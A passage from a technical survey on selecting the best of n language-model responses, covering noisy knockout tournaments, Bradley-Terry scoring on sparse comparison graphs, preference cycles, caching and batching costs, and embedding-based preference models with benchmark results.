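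Zhu and colleagues also give an algorithm that approaches the limit as $n$ grows and the allowed error shrinks. It finds the best of a small random sample, compares the other responses with that one, and holds a tournament only among those that appear to beat it. The second step is an anchor comparison with a strong anchor, and it eliminates most of the responses with few comparisons.

The number of rounds in such a search affects the waiting time. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) gives a method that uses a number of comparisons proportional to $n$, while the number of rounds grows far more slowly than $\log n$. This helps little with best-of-n selection at ordinary sizes, where a knockout has only four to six rounds.

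### What a fixed error rate leaves out

A real judge's error rate varies from pair to pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that an annotator's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% as the difference in quality between two responses grows. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same property. Under this assumption, the best response is most likely to lose when it is compared with the second-best, and voting is least effective for that pair. If the judge prefers the better response 80% of the time, a majority of seven votes is right 97% of the time, but if the judge prefers it 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

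*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* notes that methods for finding the exact best item need arbitrarily many comparisons as the win probabilities approach one half. Researchers therefore often settle for an item within a chosen distance of the best. This is usually the right goal for language models too, because a user who can barely tell two responses apart loses little by getting the worse one. The plain knockout's 59% failure rate includes many cases where the selected response is barely worse than the best.

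A more serious problem is that repeated votes on the same pair may not be independent. If a judge prefers longer answers, it will probably prefer the same long answer each time. Suppose the 80% judge is always wrong on a tenth of the pairs, and right eight times out of nine on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 80%, and the plain knockout still succeeds with probability 0.41. But three votes per match now raise this only to 0.57, and no number of votes can raise it above $0.9^4\approx0.66$, because asking the same judge the same question again removes only its random errors. Showing a pair in both orders removes the part of the shared error that comes from order, and using different judges may remove more.

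### A guarantee for finding a correct answer

Many tasks have more than one acceptable response, which makes selection easier. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse a knockout among $N$ answers to a problem with a definite solution, in which a language model compares each pair $K$ times. They assume two things about the problem:

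- The model writes a correct answer with some probability $p_{\text{gen}}$ above zero.
- For every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge prefers the correct one with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}}$, which is above one half.

The probability that the tournament returns an incorrect answer is then at most

$$(1-p_{\text{gen}})^N+\lceil\log_2N\rceil\,e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}$$

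The left-hand term is the chance that all $N$ answers are wrong, in which case no judge can pick a correct one. The other term bounds the chance that a correct answer loses to an incorrect one in any of the $\log_2 N$ rounds. Matches between two correct answers don't add to the error, since a correct answer advances either way.

The bound is valid but overstates how many votes are needed. With 16 answers, 30% of them correct on average, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the bound requires 25 votes per match to get the failure probability below 5%. Multiplying the chances of winning each round shows that 11 votes are enough.

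Chen and colleagues prove a second result that is more useful when votes are expensive. With $K$ fixed, even at one vote per match, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer at some stage of the tournament is correct, and $q$ the judge's accuracy. The winner of the next match is correct if both answers are, or if one is and the judge picks it, so

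$$p_{\text{next}}=p^2+2p(1-p)q=p+(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

If a fifth of the model's answers are correct and the judge is 80% accurate, this chance goes from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.42, 0.57 and 0.71 over the four rounds of a 16-answer tournament. With 64 answers it reaches 0.92. Sampling more answers therefore helps here, whereas going from 16 to 64 lowered a plain knockout's chance of finding the single best response from 0.41 to 0.26. Both calculations use the same tournament and judge accuracy, but they differ because a larger sample has more correct answers and still only one best response. For open-ended writing, "correct" could mean "in the top fifth of what the model writes", although the judge would then be less accurate on pairs close to the boundary.

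The assumption about the judge is strong because it covers every pair. It fails if the judge tends to prefer even one wrong answer to a correct one, however many votes each match has. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, in which each answer meets $K$ random opponents and the answer with the highest average win rate is chosen. The league requires only that some correct answers have a higher average win rate than every incorrect answer, by a margin $\Delta$. A correct answer can then lose consistently to one particular wrong answer and still come first, but the league would also fail if a wrong answer beat nearly all the others. Neither assumption implies the other, so there are problems on which the guarantee holds for the knockout but not for the league.

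The league's guarantee is also weak for groups of ordinary size. One term of its failure bound is $2Ne^{-(N-1)\Delta^2/8}$. With a margin of 30 percentage points, this term falls below 5% only when there are more than 900 answers. A league of 16 may still work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Scores from a sparse set of comparisons

A developer can get the scores needed for reinforcement learning by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to verdicts on only some of the pairs of responses. How well this works depends on how well the chosen comparisons connect the responses, which can be measured by treating them as an electrical circuit. Each response is a terminal, and each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two terminals. The *effective resistance* between two responses is the resistance of the whole network measured from their terminals. It is lower when the two are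 connected by more routes or shorter ones.

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proved that when each chosen pair is compared many times, the error in the estimated qualities grows with the square root of the comparison network's resistance, and no method can do much better. For responses of similar quality, the standard error of the difference between two fitted scores is about $2\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the effective resistance between them. In a ring of 16 responses, two opposite responses are connected by two routes of eight comparisons each, so $R=4$ and the standard error is 4 points. If all pairs are compared, $R=0.125$ and the standard error is 0.7 points.

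The average resistance between two responses is $2/n$ for all pairs, $2(n-1)/n$ for an anchor comparison that uses one of the responses as the anchor, and $(n+1)/6$ for a ring. From these averages one can work out how many judgments each design needs, by repeating its comparisons, to be as precise as a single pass over all pairs:

| Design | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, once | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
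| Random pairs, eight opponents per response | – | about 130 | about 2,300 |
| One anchor | 49 | 225 | 3,969 |
| Ring | 48 | 363 | 22,187 |

Random pairs are almost as informative per judgment as all pairs, so making half as many comparisons at random gives roughly half the information. The ring does about as well as the anchor with eight responses but wastes most of its judgments with 64, because distant responses are linked only through a long chain of comparisons, each of which adds noise.

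Theoretical results for large comparison sets are consistent with this. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied which pairs to compare when the number of judgments is fixed. Comparing all pairs, comparing everything to a single anchor, and using well-connected sparse graphs called expanders all came within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. The ring and the path, which is a ring with one comparison missing, did not. The ring is among the weakest connected designs with $n$ comparisons, though a long path with a small loop at one end would be worse. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives an upper bound on the largest error in any one score. To keep that bound small on a ring, the developer has to repeat each comparison more than about $n\log n$ times, which takes more judgments in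 total than comparing all pairs once.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that when comparisons are chosen at random among $n$ responses, all the fitted scores converge on the true ones if the expected number of opponents per response grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. This is only a factor of about $\log n$ more than random comparisons need to connect all the responses. Ignoring constant factors, $(\log n)^2$ is about 48 of 999 possible opponents for a thousand responses, which saves most of the comparisons, but about 8 of 15 for 16 responses, which saves only about half.

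A Bradley-Terry fit can also fail, because it has a unique finite solution only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Han and colleagues trace this condition to Ford in 1957. If one response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. A ring with one verdict per pair meets the condition only if each response beats the next all the way round, and then all the scores are equal. Comparing each response once with a single anchor never meets the condition, and only separates the responses that beat the anchor from those that didn't.

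A developer can avoid this problem by penalising extreme scores or counting wins. A pairwise classifier that returns probabilities also avoids it, because a 70% preference counts as 0.7 of a win for one response and 0.3 for the other. These probabilities matter when responses are compared in a ring, which NVIDIA calls circular comparison, because wins and losses alone are not enough to produce useful scores there.

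Shah and colleagues also compared pairwise judgments with direct numerical scores. They found that as judgments accumulate, the error falls at the same rate for both, apart from a constant factor, even though a pairwise judgment gives only one bit of information. Which works better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, and comparing has no built-in statistical advantage that grows with the number of responses.

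Reward model training uses far fewer comparisons per response than any of these designs. Sun and colleagues note that developers often have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, with each response in one pair. If each response had its own independent score, these comparisons couldn't rank responses from different pairs against each other. Training works because a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so a comparison between two explanations of compound interest also affects the scores of similar explanations in other pairs.

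### What cycles do to a tournament

All these calculations assume that the responses have a true order. If preferences are intransitive, a knockout with an error-free judge still finds the response that beats every other, if one exists, because that response never loses. The winner of a 16-response knockout has already beaten four opponents, so confirming that it beats every other response takes 11 more comparisons. That brings the total from 15 to 26, compared with 120 for all pairs.

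When no response beats all the others, the winner depends on the bracket. In the example of the three explanations of compound interest from the first section, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the response that sits out the first match wins. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A meet first, C wins and then loses to B.

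The damage is limited because an error-free knockout always returns a member of the *top cycle*, the smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside the group. Only another member can eliminate a member of this group. If the top cycle consists of a few excellent responses, the knockout returns one of them. But if it includes nearly every response, the winner of a 16-response knockout could be one that beats only the four opponents it met and would lose to the other 11.

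Voting theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a winner in such cases. The Copeland rule picks the response with the most wins over all pairs. The *bipartisan set* comes from a game in which two players each name a response and the player whose response is preferred wins. The best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities, and the set contains the responses that this strategy uses. In the three-way cycle, the strategy chooses each response with probability one third.

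These rules need most of the comparisons that a knockout skips. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that finding all the Copeland winners can take every one of the $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, and that finding the bipartisan set or the top cycle takes a number proportional to $n^2$. Finding even one response with the most wins takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons, according to *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026), whereas finding a response that beats all others takes only on the order of $n$. A developer who wants to use one of these rules and knows nothing in advance about the cycles therefore cannot avoid a quadratic number of comparisons. If the top cycle has at most $k$ members, the 2016 paper shows that roughly $nk$ comparisons are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, so cycles confined to a few leading responses would take relatively few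 comparisons to handle.

### Selection needs only the order

Best-of-n selection requires only that the reward model rank any two responses the same way as the true reward does, a property Sun and colleagues call *order consistency*. The exact probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model predicts do not matter. Doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, can change those probabilities but not the chosen response. Similarly, a pairwise model used in a knockout only has to give the better response a probability above 50%.

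The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore one of several ways to train a scalar reward model. Sun and colleagues propose labeling every chosen response as positive and every rejected one as negative, then training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's output is the score. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so reducing its classification errors limits its ranking errors.

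They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy annotations will mostly agree with the true order. Even the loosest conditions for this result require annotators to be right at least 91% of the time on most pairs, which the paper's own assumption about close pairs makes unlikely when all the responses come from one model. The argument that selection depends only on order doesn't need this theorem and holds for any scores.

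The theory for finding the best response doesn't fully carry over to reinforcement learning, where many methods use the size of the reward as well as its rank. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same winner as scores of 1, 2 and 30. But a method that subtracts the group average gives the middle response a reward of 0 in the first case and −9 in the second, so training would make the model less likely to produce that response only in the second case.

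## Ways to reuse computation: batching, caching and response embeddings

Comparisons among the same responses repeat a lot of work, so counting each one as a fresh run of the model can overstate the compute needed. If a judge compares 16 responses in all pairs and both orders, it reads the prompt 240 times and each response 30 times. Developers can store and reuse some of this work, run comparisons in parallel, put all the responses into one call, or have the model encode each response once as an embedding, so that later comparisons take almost no compute.

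### Storing the prompt and the first response

Causal attention makes prefix caching possible, because the computation for the start of an input doesn't depend on what follows. For pairwise comparisons, the server can process the prompt once, continue with each response in first position, and store the results. Each comparison then only requires processing the second response. The server can't reuse that work with a different first response, because the computation for the second response depends on the first.

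For all pairs in both orders, the judge reads the prompt once, each of the $n$ responses once in first position, and a second response for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. The total is

$$P+nL+n(n-1)L=P+n^2L$$

With a 500-token prompt and 16 responses of 1,000 tokens, this is 256,500 tokens instead of 600,000. The saving is large, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of responses. The same reasoning gives totals for the other methods:

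| Method, 16 responses | Tokens read without caching | Tokens read with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar scoring | 24,000 | 16,500 |
| One anchor | 40,000 | 17,500 |
| Knockout | 37,500 | about 25,000 |
| Ring | 40,000 | 32,500 |
| All pairs, one order | 300,000 | 135,500 |
| All pairs, both orders | 600,000 | 256,500 |

Among the low-compute methods, caching helps the anchor comparison most. If the anchor always comes first, the judge processes the prompt and anchor once and then each response once, which is only 6% more processing than scalar scoring with a cached prompt. Every response also appears in the same position, so a constant position bias affects them all equally. The knockout figure assumes that a winner shown first in its last match can stay first in the next one and reuse its cached computation.

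The longer the prompt, the more caching saves. For the 16 summaries of a 20,000-token document in the earlier example, comparing all pairs in both orders takes about 5 million tokens without caching and 148,000 with it. Scalar scoring takes 328,000 tokens without caching, more than twice the cached pairwise total, and 28,000 with it.

This caching uses memory. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B stores about 0.13 megabytes of keys and values per token at 16-bit precision, so the prompt and all 16 first responses take about 2.2 gigabytes. The weights use 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves room for the prefixes of fewer than 30 prompts at a time. The developer can avoid most of this memory use by running all the comparisons that share a first response together and then deleting that response's stored data. Only the prompt and one first response, about 0.2 gigabytes, then have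 to stay in memory between comparisons.

Caching helps much less if the judge writes out its reasoning. When all pairs are compared in both orders with 1,000-token verdicts, the judge writes 240,000 tokens, and caching doesn't reduce that number. Caching lowers total compute by 26% if writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, and by 11% if it takes ten times as much. For a knockout tournament with each match judged in one order, caching saves at most about 15%.

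When a generative judge scores a single response, the developer can reuse that score in any number of comparisons without repeating the reasoning. Reasoning about a pair of responses applies only to that pair.

### Running comparisons together

Batching lets independent comparisons run at the same time, so a method with more comparisons but fewer rounds can finish sooner, though batching doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

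*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) studied batching for ranking search results. The task was to find the ten most relevant of 100 documents that a conventional search engine had retrieved for a query, using a language model to compare two documents at a time. Earlier work had favoured heapsort, a sorting method that needs few comparisons. But each heapsort comparison depends on the previous result, so they have to run one by one. Quicksort compares one document, the pivot, with all the others. These comparisons are independent, so they can share a batch.

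The team counted each batch as one call, whatever its size. Without batching, heapsort needed the fewest calls. With just two comparisons per batch, quicksort needed about 44% fewer calls than heapsort, averaged over five language models and eight datasets. They also timed both methods on six of the datasets, using a 780-million-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The averages over those datasets are:

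| Method | Comparisons | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 212 | 212 | 25.0 |
| Quicksort, batches of 2 | 233 | 121 | 27.6 |
| Quicksort, batches of 128 | 233 | 13 | 4.6 |

With large batches, quicksort ran 5.5 times as fast as heapsort, despite making 10% more comparisons. With batches of two, it made 43% fewer calls than heapsort but took slightly longer, so the number of calls is a poor guide to running time when batches are small. The longer time is odd, because the team's separate test of single passes on the same GPU showed almost no slowdown for batches of up to eight.

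Quicksort's rankings were also somewhat worse in the timed runs, scoring lower on all six datasets and averaging 0.43 against 0.47 on a standard measure of the top ten results that runs from 0 to 1, although Wisznia and colleagues call the quality similar. Batching can't be the cause, since it doesn't change which comparisons the algorithm makes. The more likely cause is that the model's judgments were inconsistent, which affects the two algorithms differently.

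Larger judges may not get the same speedup, because an 8-billion-parameter classifier reading 2,500 tokens per pair leaves much less of an A100 idle than a small model reading two short documents. A judge that writes out its reasoning would still get a large speedup.

The paper uses "caching" to mean storing the verdict on a pair in case the algorithm compares the same pair again, which is different from prefix caching. Bubblesort, which repeatedly compares neighbours in a list, repeats pairs so often that stored verdicts cut its calls by 46% on average, though it still needed more calls than heapsort. Knockouts and all-pairs comparisons never repeat a pair, so storing verdicts would save them no calls. Drawing random opponents for each response can repeat pairs, in which case stored verdicts would save some calls.

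A developer could also use pivots for best-of-n selection. The judge compares every response with a randomly chosen one, the pivot, and the developer keeps the responses that beat it. The process repeats until one response is left or nothing beats the pivot. With an error-free judge and 16 responses, this takes 25 comparisons in 2.9 rounds on average, while a knockout takes 15 comparisons in four rounds. If each verdict takes 4.9 seconds and there are enough GPUs to run each round's comparisons in parallel, the pivot method takes about 14 seconds and the knockout about 20. All the comparisons in a round also share the pivot, which suits prefix caching. The method is fragile, though, because if the best response is the pivot, a single wrong verdict in favour of any other response eliminates it.

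### Judging all the responses in one call

A *listwise* judge, such as RewardAnything from Yu and colleagues, takes all the responses in a single input, so it doesn't need caching to avoid processing them repeatedly. RewardAnything's input also contains the prompt and a principle in ordinary language, such as a preference for concise answers without jargon. It outputs reasoning, a score for each response, and a ranking from best to worst.

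The accuracy part of the judge's training reward has 85% of the weight and compares the judge's evaluation with reference scores and rankings. It penalises swapping two responses more heavily when their reference scores are far apart, and gives partial credit for scores close to the reference. The remaining 15% concerns the output itself, including two checks that a judge returning one number for one response can't fail: whether it has scored all or most of the responses, and whether its scores agree with its own ranking.

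If this judge read the 16,500 tokens of the 16-response example and wrote one evaluation of the maximum 2,048 tokens, it would use as much compute as reading about 22,600 tokens, assuming that a written token takes as much compute as three read ones. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens about each response separately would use the equivalent of 72,000. If a written token takes as much compute as ten read ones, the totals are 37,000 and 184,000. Most of the reduction comes from writing less, since the 16 responses share 2,048 tokens, or 128 each. A listwise judge that reasoned about each response at the same length as the one-response judge would lose most of its advantage.

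With 64 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the listwise judge's input is 64,500 tokens long, and attention adds about 98% to the compute for a model of width 4,096. The judge would need about 30% more operations than a scalar model of the same size that reads each response separately, even if the scalar model rereads the prompt every time. Sixteen responses with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each would make an input of 256,500 tokens, which is more than many models can accept.

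Order effects are also harder to correct in a list. A pair has two orders, and a developer can run both, but 16 responses have about 21 trillion. RewardAnything's training reward has no term that checks whether the scores stay the same in another order. A developer could rotate the list so that each response appears once in every position. This takes 16 calls and, with a cached prompt, reads 256,500 tokens, the same number as comparing all pairs in both orders with prefix caching, but it writes only 16 evaluations instead of 240. Shuffling a few times, as Liu and colleagues do with DeepSeek's reward model, takes fewer calls but averages out only part of the effect.

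### Turning each response into a vector

All these methods still require the judge to read one response with another in its context. "Beyond Bradley-Terry Models" (Zhang et al.) introduces the General Preference Model, which reads each response once, on its own, and returns a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, instead of a single score. A fixed formula then computes the preference between any two responses from their embeddings.

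The network is a language model with a small output layer, much like a scalar reward model. The numbers come in $k$ pairs, which can be written as $(a^{(l)}, b^{(l)})$ for $l=1,\dots,k$. A second small layer reads only the prompt $x$ and produces a weight $\lambda_l(x)\ge 0$ for each pair of numbers, so that different qualities can count more for different prompts. The preference score for response $i$ over response $j$ is

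$$s(i\succ j)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\left(a_i^{(l)}b_j^{(l)}-b_i^{(l)}a_j^{(l)}\right)$$

and the logistic function turns it into a probability, $P(i\succ j)=\sigma(s(i\succ j))$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of every term. Mathematicians call such a formula *skew-symmetric*. The order of the responses therefore can't affect the result, as with a scalar model.

Judging 16 responses therefore takes 16 passes through the network, the same as for a scalar model. Computing the 120 preferences takes a few thousand multiplications and additions, compared with hundreds of trillions of operations for the passes. Training also takes about as much compute as for a scalar model, since the loss has the same form, with the new preference score in place of the difference between two rewards.

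The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Take one pair of numbers with weight 1, let $a$ be the response's reward $r$, and fix $b$ at 1 for every response. Then

$$s(i\succ j)=r_i\cdot 1-1\cdot r_j=r_i-r_j$$

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry difference.

The formula can represent a cycle when $b$ varies as well. Zhang and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 to keep training stable, so with one pair of numbers, every response is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$. The formula becomes $s(i\succ j)=\lambda\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$, and a response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If the three explanations of compound interest are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each wins with a score of 0.87 if the weight $\lambda$ is 1, which is a 70% preference. If all the responses lie on a short arc, the sine is nearly equal to the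 difference in angle, and the model behaves almost like Bradley-Terry.

Longer embeddings can represent more complicated preferences. The paper proves that embeddings of $2k$ numbers can reproduce any set of preference scores among $2k$ responses. For 16 responses, that is up to 16 numbers each, while the paper's experiments used between two and eight. The theorem shows only that suitable embeddings exist. The network has to produce each one from a single response, without access to the response it will be compared with. If two long proofs differ in a single step, a judge that takes both as input can compare them directly, but an embedding is useful only if it already contains the relevant information about that step.

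### Accuracy with embeddings

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Using embeddings instead of Bradley-Terry raised accuracy from 74.85% to 82.29% when the base model was Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.56% to 91.90% when it was Llama-3.1-8B.

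These are the best results from four embedding sizes, and the best size was different for each base model. With only two numbers per response, accuracy was 80.33% for Gemma-2B and 91.37% for Llama. The paper also reports results without the prompt-dependent weights, the scaling to length 1, or both. All 16 Gemma-2B variants scored above 80%, well ahead of Bradley-Terry. The Llama variants ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, and three of the 16 did worse than Bradley-Terry, so the improvement for the larger model is no bigger than the variation from these design choices.

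The General Preference Model is also the vector-based alternative that got 100% accuracy on the four cyclic datasets from the first section. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 examples, and the models trained on them for 50 passes. The reported accuracy is on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs. This confirms that embeddings can represent cycles, but it is weak evidence that a model would predict cycles correctly for new prompts.

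A later test by another group found almost no advantage on ordinary preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both kinds of model from the same two base models on a version of the same preference data. They used RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model has to choose the best of four responses, which makes it closer to best-of-n selection. Taking the range over the embedding sizes in each paper's main comparison, the scores are:

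| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 80.33 to 82.29 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.37 to 91.90 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 to 56.40 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 69.69 to 70.08 |

Huang and colleagues used embeddings of two and four numbers, while the best RewardBench results came from six and eight. They were also testing a rival to their own method. Still, with Gemma-2B, embeddings of two numbers were enough to beat Bradley-Terry by more than 5 points on the original benchmark, and that gain disappeared on the new one.

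Huang and colleagues also found a theoretical weakness that matters for choosing the best response. With two numbers per response, the General Preference Model can't represent a cycle of responses together with another response that beats them all. The members of a cycle are spread around more than half of the circle, so no point can have all of them within half a turn ahead of it. Using more numbers per response allows the model to represent some such cases, but they prove that for any fixed embedding size, there is a cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats all its members.

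Their solution is to add a scalar reward to the formula, making the score $r_i-r_j$ plus the embedding term. A clearly better response can then get a high reward and win every comparison, while the embeddings represent any cycles among the others. This hybrid still takes one pass per response. On RewardBench 2, it reached 57.63% with Gemma-2B, 1.7 points above Bradley-Terry, and 70.95% with Llama, 0.85 points above.

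Those gains are small compared with the effect of other design choices. In the Llama version with four embedding numbers and a scalar reward, removing the limit on embedding length raised the average from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than any complete version of the hybrid. In the category Huang and colleagues emphasize, where several answers are equally correct, the Llama hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single question.

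### Training language models with embeddings

Zhang and colleagues also used their model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two self-play methods that reward a response for beating other responses from the same language model. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. After three rounds of training, replacing Bradley-Terry rewards with embeddings had these effects:

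| Preference model and training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | +17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | +20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | +22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | +65% |

Across all three rounds, answers were longer and the plain win rate rose in all 12 comparisons, but the length-controlled rate fell in 10. The paper suggests that embeddings may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, which tend to be long. But if the extra length made the answers better, a fair correction for length shouldn't usually have reversed the result. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of ten, the language models trained with the 8B embeddings scored lower than their Bradley-Terry counterparts in all six comparisons, although those trained with the 2B embeddings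 scored higher in four of six.

With a variant that adjusts the training loss for answer length, the length-controlled rates were nearly equal, at 45.55% for embeddings and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry, but answers were still 8% longer with embeddings. Huang and colleagues also report, citing their own preliminary experiments and the earlier paper, that training with the General Preference Model tends to produce longer responses.

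The length problem seems to depend on how the training method uses the embeddings. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used embeddings of six numbers to reward rollout groups of eight responses. For each of the three pairs of numbers, they calculated how well each response did against the rest of its group, then put the three results on a common scale before combining them. This stops one quality, such as length, from dominating the reward because its scores vary most. The method also reduces the weight of any pair that starts to dominate during training. They put the added compute at about that of running any learned reward model.

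With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, against 41.92% for a standard method with Bradley-Terry rewards, and its answers were 15% shorter. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it uses results from the third pass through the training data and the Bradley-Terry run had peaked earlier. Embeddings also explain only part of the difference. Using one common scale for all three pairs of numbers lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made answers longer again, and switching off the mechanism that reweights the pairs lowered it by 3.67 points. With a single pair, the method reached 44.21%, only a little above Bradley-Terry.

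Umer and colleagues tested only one base language model and relied on automated judges, so the size of the gain needs confirmation. But they did show that embeddings can supply useful rewards for a whole rollout group without a quadratic number of model passes.

It is unclear how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by encoding each response separately instead of using a judge that reads two responses together. Zhang and colleagues present their embedding model as an alternative to such judges that requires less compute, but every table in their paper compares it only with Bradley-Terry models. The main experiments of Huang and colleagues and of Umer and colleagues don't include a pairwise classifier either. A direct test would train a scalar model, an embedding model and a pairwise classifier from the same base model on the same data, then have each choose among the same responses.

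## Experiments on choosing the best of n responses

Sampling several responses is useful only if the developer can tell which one is good. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measure how often models solve tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, in one attempt and in at least one of five. The success rate with five attempts is 13.0 points higher for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1, and a perfect selector would achieve the full gain. Researchers have tried pairwise models as selectors since 2023, and they usually report a gain over scoring responses one at a time. But few of their experiments keep compute equal, and most also change the judge's size, its training data or whether it reasons.

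### A small classifier that compares every pair

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, sent each instruction to 11 open-source language models and trained PairRanker, a classifier with 400 million parameters, to choose among the responses. PairRanker reads the instruction and two responses together. Its training target was an automatic measure of how similar each response is to a reference answer. Training on five random pairs per instruction, out of a possible 55, gave good enough results and took two days on one GPU.

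To choose a response, PairRanker compared all 55 pairs in both orders, which takes 110 passes, and returned a confidence for each. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of turning these outputs into a choice:

- add up each response's confidences over all its comparisons,
- count each response's wins, or
- run a sequential scan, which keeps a running champion and makes only $n-1$ comparisons.

Adding up the confidences worked best, so the main test used that method. ChatGPT was given the reference answers and ranked the responses to 5,000 new instructions by comparing them in pairs. PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Two models that score each response separately reached 3.50 and 3.66, always using the best single language model gave 3.90, and choosing at random gave 6.14. PairRanker used far more compute, with 110 passes per instruction compared with 11 for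 the separate scorers. The separate scorers were also older reranking designs, not Bradley-Terry reward models.

The appendix shows how much the scan loses. There the task was to choose among several outputs of one model, with 15 candidates from each of two sampling methods. The columns give the model's default output, the better-known separate scorer (SummaReranker) and the three ways of using PairRanker:

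| Task and measure | Default | Separate scorer | Scan | Win count | Summed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 44.56 | 47.16 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| Translation, BLEU | 19.29 | 19.40 | 20.36 | 20.30 | 20.47 |
| Sentences from given concepts, CIDEr | 15.48 | 15.29 | 15.93 | 15.91 | 15.86 |

All three measures score overlap with reference texts, and higher is better. The scan kept 96% of the full matrix's improvement on summaries and 91% on translation, and it scored slightly higher than the full matrix on the third task. For 15 candidates, the scan makes 14 comparisons, while the full matrix covers 105 pairs. Counting wins over the whole matrix never beat the scan in this table, so the extra comparisons helped only when the confidences were also used.

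The scan did much worse in the calculations for an 80% accurate judge, where it found the best of 16 responses only 24% of the time. The results differ partly because these measures give a near-best choice almost the same score as the best one. Jiang and colleagues also found that PairRanker was more accurate on pairs that were further apart in quality, so its mistakes tended to cause only a small loss in quality.

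### Knockouts with judges that reason

*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) was an early paper to use a knockout tournament for best-of-n selection. Its language model judges its own responses, so it needs no separate reward model. In *PairJudge RM* (2025), Liu, Yao and colleagues tested knockout selection on mathematics. Their judge, PairJudge, is a 7-billion-parameter generative model that reads a problem and two solutions, reasons about both, and labels each correct or incorrect.

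The training data came from tournaments too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 24 solutions to each of about 426,000 problems. For problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the solutions in knockout tournaments. The 343,000 tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons, and Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of them. After removing verdicts in the wrong format, the team trained on 432,000 comparisons.

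Unlike an ordinary knockout, PairJudge's tournament compares two solutions only if their final answers differ. If PairJudge labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament stops once all the remaining solutions agree. These rules save many comparisons, since the figures for the training tournaments work out to an average of 6.4 each, while an ordinary knockout of 24 solutions takes 23.

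The team then had three language models write 16, 32 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and in the harder Olympiad Bench. Averaged over all of these, the selectors chose a correct solution this often:

| Selector | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Three scalar reward models | 64.2–66.1% | 28.7–30.0% |
| Four process reward models | 62.7–66.3% | 24.6–28.1% |
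| Pairwise model without reasoning | 62.4% | 27.8% |
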